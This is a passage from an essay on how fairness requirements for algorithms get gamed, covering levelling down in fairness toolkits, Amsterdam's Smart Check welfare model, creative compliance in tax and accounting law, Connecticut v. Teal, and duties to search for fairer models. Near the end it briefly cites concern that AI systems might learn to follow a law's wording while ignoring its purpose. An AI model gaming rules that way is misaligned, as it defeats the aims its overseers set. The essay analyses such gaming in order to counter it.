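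Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult Income data, let it build more complex models, and used it to equalise three measures in turn. Each time, it raised the rate of the worse-off group and lowered that of the better-off group. IBM's toolkit did the same on German credit data. These tests don't show that the losses were avoidable, since raising one group's rate may require some loss elsewhere, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. A study of image recognition that they cite found worse results. Most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

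Developers may not notice when a system closes the gap between groups by doing worse for one of them, because fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap. If a hospital published the rate for each group, readers could see whether its system had gone from 90% and 70% to 70% for both.

Some people exploit the same weakness on purpose. The firm that Dwork and colleagues describe, which picks unqualified minority applicants to build a case against their group, satisfies demographic parity as fully as a careful employer. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that several fairness measures can be abused this way, but parity particularly easily. Parity limits only how many members of a group a firm accepts, so the firm can choose which ones.

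Dwork and colleagues give another example, in which an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups. It picks people who are likely to be interested from the group it wants to reach, and people who are very unlikely to be interested from the other. As a result, nearly all the customers come from the first group.

### What if nobody agrees on the value?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that people often disagree about what counts as fair, whereas the researchers who trained the boat agreed that they wanted it to race. Northpointe could say that COMPAS did exactly what it should, because a score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. ProPublica criticized it using a different definition of fairness. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool has to violate some reasonable standard of fairness, so a critic can always find one that it fails. On this view,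 a critic who accuses a company of gaming is only expressing a preference for a different definition.

The purpose of a fairness requirement is often hard to identify. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that moral assumptions often stay implicit in both fairness metrics and the reasoning of the EU's highest court. Laws are also compromises. The four-fifths threshold may have been a midpoint between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and no single purpose explains a number chosen that way. If legislators deliberately left an exemption in a law to win votes, a company that uses the exemption is doing what they allowed.

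Some people defend even levelling down. Strict egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they think abolishing public housing to end unequal access to it improves things in at least one respect. Others defend levelling down when it has good effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two American examples. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state resolved a dispute over same-sex marriage. Both governments withdrew a benefit from everybody, Jackson to keep Black residents out and Benton County to hasten equal access.

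One reply is that people can disagree about what fairness requires and still agree that certain results are unfair. The interviewing firm fails almost any serious account of fairness because it treated equally able people differently, denied most of the able minority applicants a real chance, and filled ten interview places without much regard to ability. The cancer system that drops to 70% for both groups fails every account except strict egalitarianism, and Mittelstadt and colleagues note that strict egalitarians are rare because most egalitarians also care about people's welfare. This reply works for extreme cases, but it doesn't settle whether a court should prefer a tool with equal error rates or one whose scores mean the same thing for everybody.

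Another reply is that concealment is wrong whichever account of fairness is correct. Someone who thinks demographic parity is a bad standard can still object when a bank shows a regulator a model it does not use, because the regulator then cannot judge the real model by any standard. But this is an objection to dishonesty rather than unfairness, and it does not apply to a training process that levels down without hiding anything.

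In disputed cases, reviewers can also look at how the company chose its metric. A company that registered its metric and reasons in advance has a better defence than one that tried several metrics and picked one its model passed. It helps to ask whether the company would have kept the metric if its model had failed on it. Records made before the results are much better evidence of this than a later explanation.

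These replies support a limited version of the comparison. People can recognise gaming without a complete theory of fairness, but they need to agree on at least part of what the test was for. If they agree on none of it, calling the result gaming adds nothing to their disagreement about values.

### Smart Check, an open attempt that failed

A fairness effort can fail without being gaming, as Amsterdam's experience with a welfare model called Smart Check shows. The model flagged welfare applications that might need investigation for fraud. The project was sensitive because an algorithm had played a leading role in a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

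Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on the effort. Officials consulted academics, chose an explainable model over more opaque ones, and adjusted it when early tests showed ethnic bias. They also sought the opinion of a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

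Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam published an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. In it, the city said the model used 15 pieces of data and treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also claimed that the model was better than staff at deciding which applications deserved investigation. It promised to judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

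The pilot, which scored real applications, contradicted both claims. The model was still biased, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and it was no better than the caseworkers. Political pressure was growing too, and the city shelved the project in autumn 2024.

Smart Check passed most of its tests in development and then failed in use. An outsider would see the same pattern if an agency had gamed the tests, but the city's conduct suggests that it didn't. The city gave reporters its code and documents as soon as they asked, committed in advance to a test on real cases, and abandoned the model when that test went badly. European data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' analysis themselves and returned the totals. They could have altered the totals, but there is little reason to suspect this because the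 results were unfavorable to the city.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts Amsterdam with Rotterdam, which told the reporters it had never run code to check whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Neither had gamed a fairness test, because neither had set one. Amsterdam's failure was visible only because the city had tried to measure fairness.

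The city's openness did not settle whether it should have built the model at all, and passing every test in the pilot would not have settled it either. Some critics think that certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, however evenly a model treats each group. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can identify discrimination only after it has happened. She would rather deal with its deeper causes than add "some optimization on top".

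### Tighter rules and creative compliance

An obvious response to gaming is to write a better test. Adding equalized odds to demographic parity would expose the interviewing firm, and requiring figures for Black women would expose an employer that hires none. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates, for example by requiring a cancer system to find at least 85% of future cases in every group, which a hospital could not achieve by neglecting white patients.

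But a system can meet a minimum detection rate in a useless way. If it flags every patient, it finds 100% of cancers but overloads the hospital with scans of healthy people. So the rule also needs a limit on unnecessary scans, and somebody has to choose both the minimum and the limit.

Tax lawyers have long been familiar with this process. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, British employers owed national insurance, a payroll charge, on wages but not on shares, so financial firms paid large bonuses in shares. After the government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, firms paid bonuses in fine wine, which was not traded on any recognised exchange but which employees could turn into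 cash immediately.

Companies can use a law's detailed definitions to work out how to avoid it. British companies had to include the losses and debts of their subsidiaries in their accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if another company owned more than half its shares or controlled who sat on its board. McBarnet describes companies that owned exactly half the shares in another company and appointed exactly half its directors, but gave their own directors two votes each. They ran the other company and kept its debts out of their accounts. Parliament responded with a broader definition based on who actually exercised control. Companies then formed equal partnerships in which each could claim that neither partner had control.

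*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated what happens when a rule becomes precise enough for a computer to check. In each market, 80 firms learned by trial and error which of seven strategies paid best, from exceeding the legal standard to ignoring it. He counted the firms operating just inside the legal limit and calculated an index of harm to consumers.

| Type of rule | Firms just inside the limit | Harm index |
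|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, adjusted in response to harm | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, with randomised audits and checks on harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Precise rules led firms to move closer to the limit and raised harm. Updating the rules helped little. Even the last design, which included direct checks for harm and randomised audits, did no better than the vague rule. Most of its benefit came from the direct checks, since harm rose to 0.197 without them and only to 0.179 without the audits.

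The data are entirely artificial, and the result depends partly on assumptions, such as that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when rules are easier for computers to read. The simulation therefore supports the idea that precise rules could encourage gaming, but it can't be used to estimate how much they do. In hiring, the equivalent check on harm would be whether the able applicants in each group got jobs.

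Rule-makers can also search for loopholes before a law takes effect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) does this for the EU's AI Act by cataloguing strategies that firms might use to get around it, much as security experts attack their own software. This prevents only the failures that somebody predicts. Precise rules let honest companies know in advance what to do and leave officials little room to favour or punish anyone arbitrarily, but they also let dishonest companies know exactly how little they have to do.

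### Judging substance instead of form

Lawyers distinguish such rules from standards. A rule fixes the requirement in advance, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. A standard states an aim, such as treating applicants fairly, and leaves officials or judges to apply it to each case. Literal compliance is less useful under a standard, because an official can ask whether the company achieved the aim.

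Some countries apply this approach to tax through anti-avoidance doctrines. In *Ramsay*, a British case from the early 1980s, a taxpayer created an artificial loss through a circle of loans and sales that cancelled one another out. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and disregarded the loss. Australia has a general anti-avoidance rule that serves a similar purpose. An employment regulator with such a power could disregard interviews that a firm held to balance its figures, with no intention of hiring the people it invited.

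McBarnet found that these powers were weaker in practice than on paper. After the judges in *Ramsay* remarked that the transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch", advisers designed later schemes with a documented business purpose and a longer timetable. Companies and their lawyers also demanded guidance on what broad principles meant, and the guidance became a new set of rules to work around.

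Officials were cautious too. From 1991, a British panel could require companies to depart from specific accounting rules when following them would give a misleading picture. By 2001, it had never used that power against creative compliance. It risked losing in court, and its chairman called its powers "draconian". The panel also worried that the power was too blunt, and that it should not be used to counter something "which Parliament, rightly or wrongly ...". Critics argue that such powers leave people uncertain about the law, penalise them retrospectively and give officials too much discretion, which are serious objections on any account of the rule of law.

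Britain's Finance Act 2013 limits this discretion in a way that could also suit fairness law. Its general anti-abuse rule covers only arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Officials cannot use it merely because they disagree with a taxpayer's reading of the law. A similar fairness rule would catch the interviewing firm but not a company that had openly chosen one defensible metric over another. It would also miss many moderately unfair systems.

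McBarnet concludes that changing the law is not enough while companies and their advisers treat it as material they can shape to their advantage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems, which might learn to follow the wording of a law and ignore its purpose. It suggests designing them to use accepted methods of legal reasoning, or to treat the law as a standard for their actions instead of just avoiding penalties. If such training worked, it could reduce gaming by the model itself, but it would not stop a company from choosing, before the model ran, a metric that makes its system look fair.

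### Why balanced totals are no defence

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an employer can excuse an unfair test with balanced final figures. A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. Black candidates passed much less often than white candidates, and some of those who failed sued. About a month before the trial, the agency made its promotions, using what an appeal court described as an affirmative action programme.

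| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed the exam | 54% | 80% |
| Won promotion | 22.9% | 13.5% |

The impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.68 on the exam, but they were ultimately promoted at the higher rate. The agency argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the law protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black candidates was no defense against the claims of others whom the exam had shut out. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills the job required. Brennan also cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children for a particular job. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people it employed in that job, but this had not excused its refusal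 to hire the mothers.

The "bottom line" approach in the Uniform Guidelines only guided federal agencies in choosing which employers to pursue, so individuals could still sue over a single stage of the selection process.

The four dissenting judges accepted that the law aims to protect individuals, but argued that disparate impact is a way of proving discrimination through group figures, so a plaintiff who relies on such figures for the exam should have to accept them for the whole process. They warned that employers would have to drop their tests or pay for expensive studies to justify them, and that public employers with little money might hire by quota. Lasker (1990), in *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense*, also criticised the decision and noted that most federal courts that had previously considered the defence had accepted it.

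*Teal* stops an employer from using good results for some members of a group to justify an arbitrary barrier for others. Employers can no longer rely on one final number and must be ready to defend every stage. Judges get more discretion, because they have to decide whether each test is related to the job. The dissent's warning about quotas also suggests a new form of gaming, in which an employer balances the numbers at every stage without assessing who is capable.

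The ruling alone would not solve the interviewing firm's case. Its interview rates are equal, so there is no disparity at that stage on which to base a statistical claim. The rejected minority applicants would do better to claim disparate treatment. An employer facing such a claim usually gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the plaintiff can try to prove that this reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. If the firm said it had invited the best candidates, evidence that it read only the majority's applications carefully would undermine that defence.

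Pretext is the closest legal counterpart to fairwashing by explanation, because the court asks whether the stated reason is the true one. This inquiry can expose a false reason no matter which metric the company passed, but it requires evidence of how the company actually decided, and neither side can confidently predict what a judge or jury will believe. It also helps little when nobody lied and the algorithm met a badly chosen target.

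### A duty to look for a fairer model

US disparate impact law leaves the plaintiff to identify a less discriminatory alternative. A stricter law could require the company to search for one before it uses a model. Such a rule would suit machine learning because models with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups very differently.

Suppose an employer has three candidate models.

| | Correct predictions | Impact ratio |
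|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 83.8% | 0.88 |
| Model C | 79% | 0.97 |

A duty to search would stop the employer from using model A and claiming that the disparity was unavoidable. It would also remove the advantage of not looking, because a company that never trained model B would have broken the duty. It would not settle whether the employer should give up nearly five points of accuracy for model C. If a regulator sets a fixed tolerance, such as one point, the duty is predictable, but companies have a reason to search only up to that limit. Requiring a "reasonable" search instead leaves the regulator more discretion, but companies cannot know when they have done enough.

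The search can go wrong in the same ways as other fairness tests. A company could try a few similar models and report finding nothing better, or choose a model that looks fair only on the data it searched. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that levelling down is also likely if a developer tries many designs and keeps the most accurate one whose disparity is below a threshold. The company should therefore have to report how many people in each group gain or lose under the alternative model, and test that model on new data.

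### Leaving the decision to judges

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) doubt that any written test could capture European equality law. The law deliberately provides no single framework for deciding what counts as discrimination. Judges interpret it in the context of each case, and they may disagree about which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be to count, or whether a reason justifies it. A developer who programs one answer to these questions into a model replaces the law with a simpler rule.

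This flexibility makes gaming harder, because a company has no threshold to aim at and a judge can respond to a trick that no legislator foresaw. But an honest developer has no threshold to follow either, and two courts may treat similar systems differently. People harmed by a system also have to wait for a case to reach a judge, which took years for the customer an Austrian mobile phone company refused.

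Wachter and colleagues propose more consistent procedures for identifying and assessing automated discrimination. They do not reject statistics, but would leave the final interpretation to judges. A company could then use fairness metrics to find problems early and prepare evidence, but satisfying one would not guarantee that its system was lawful.
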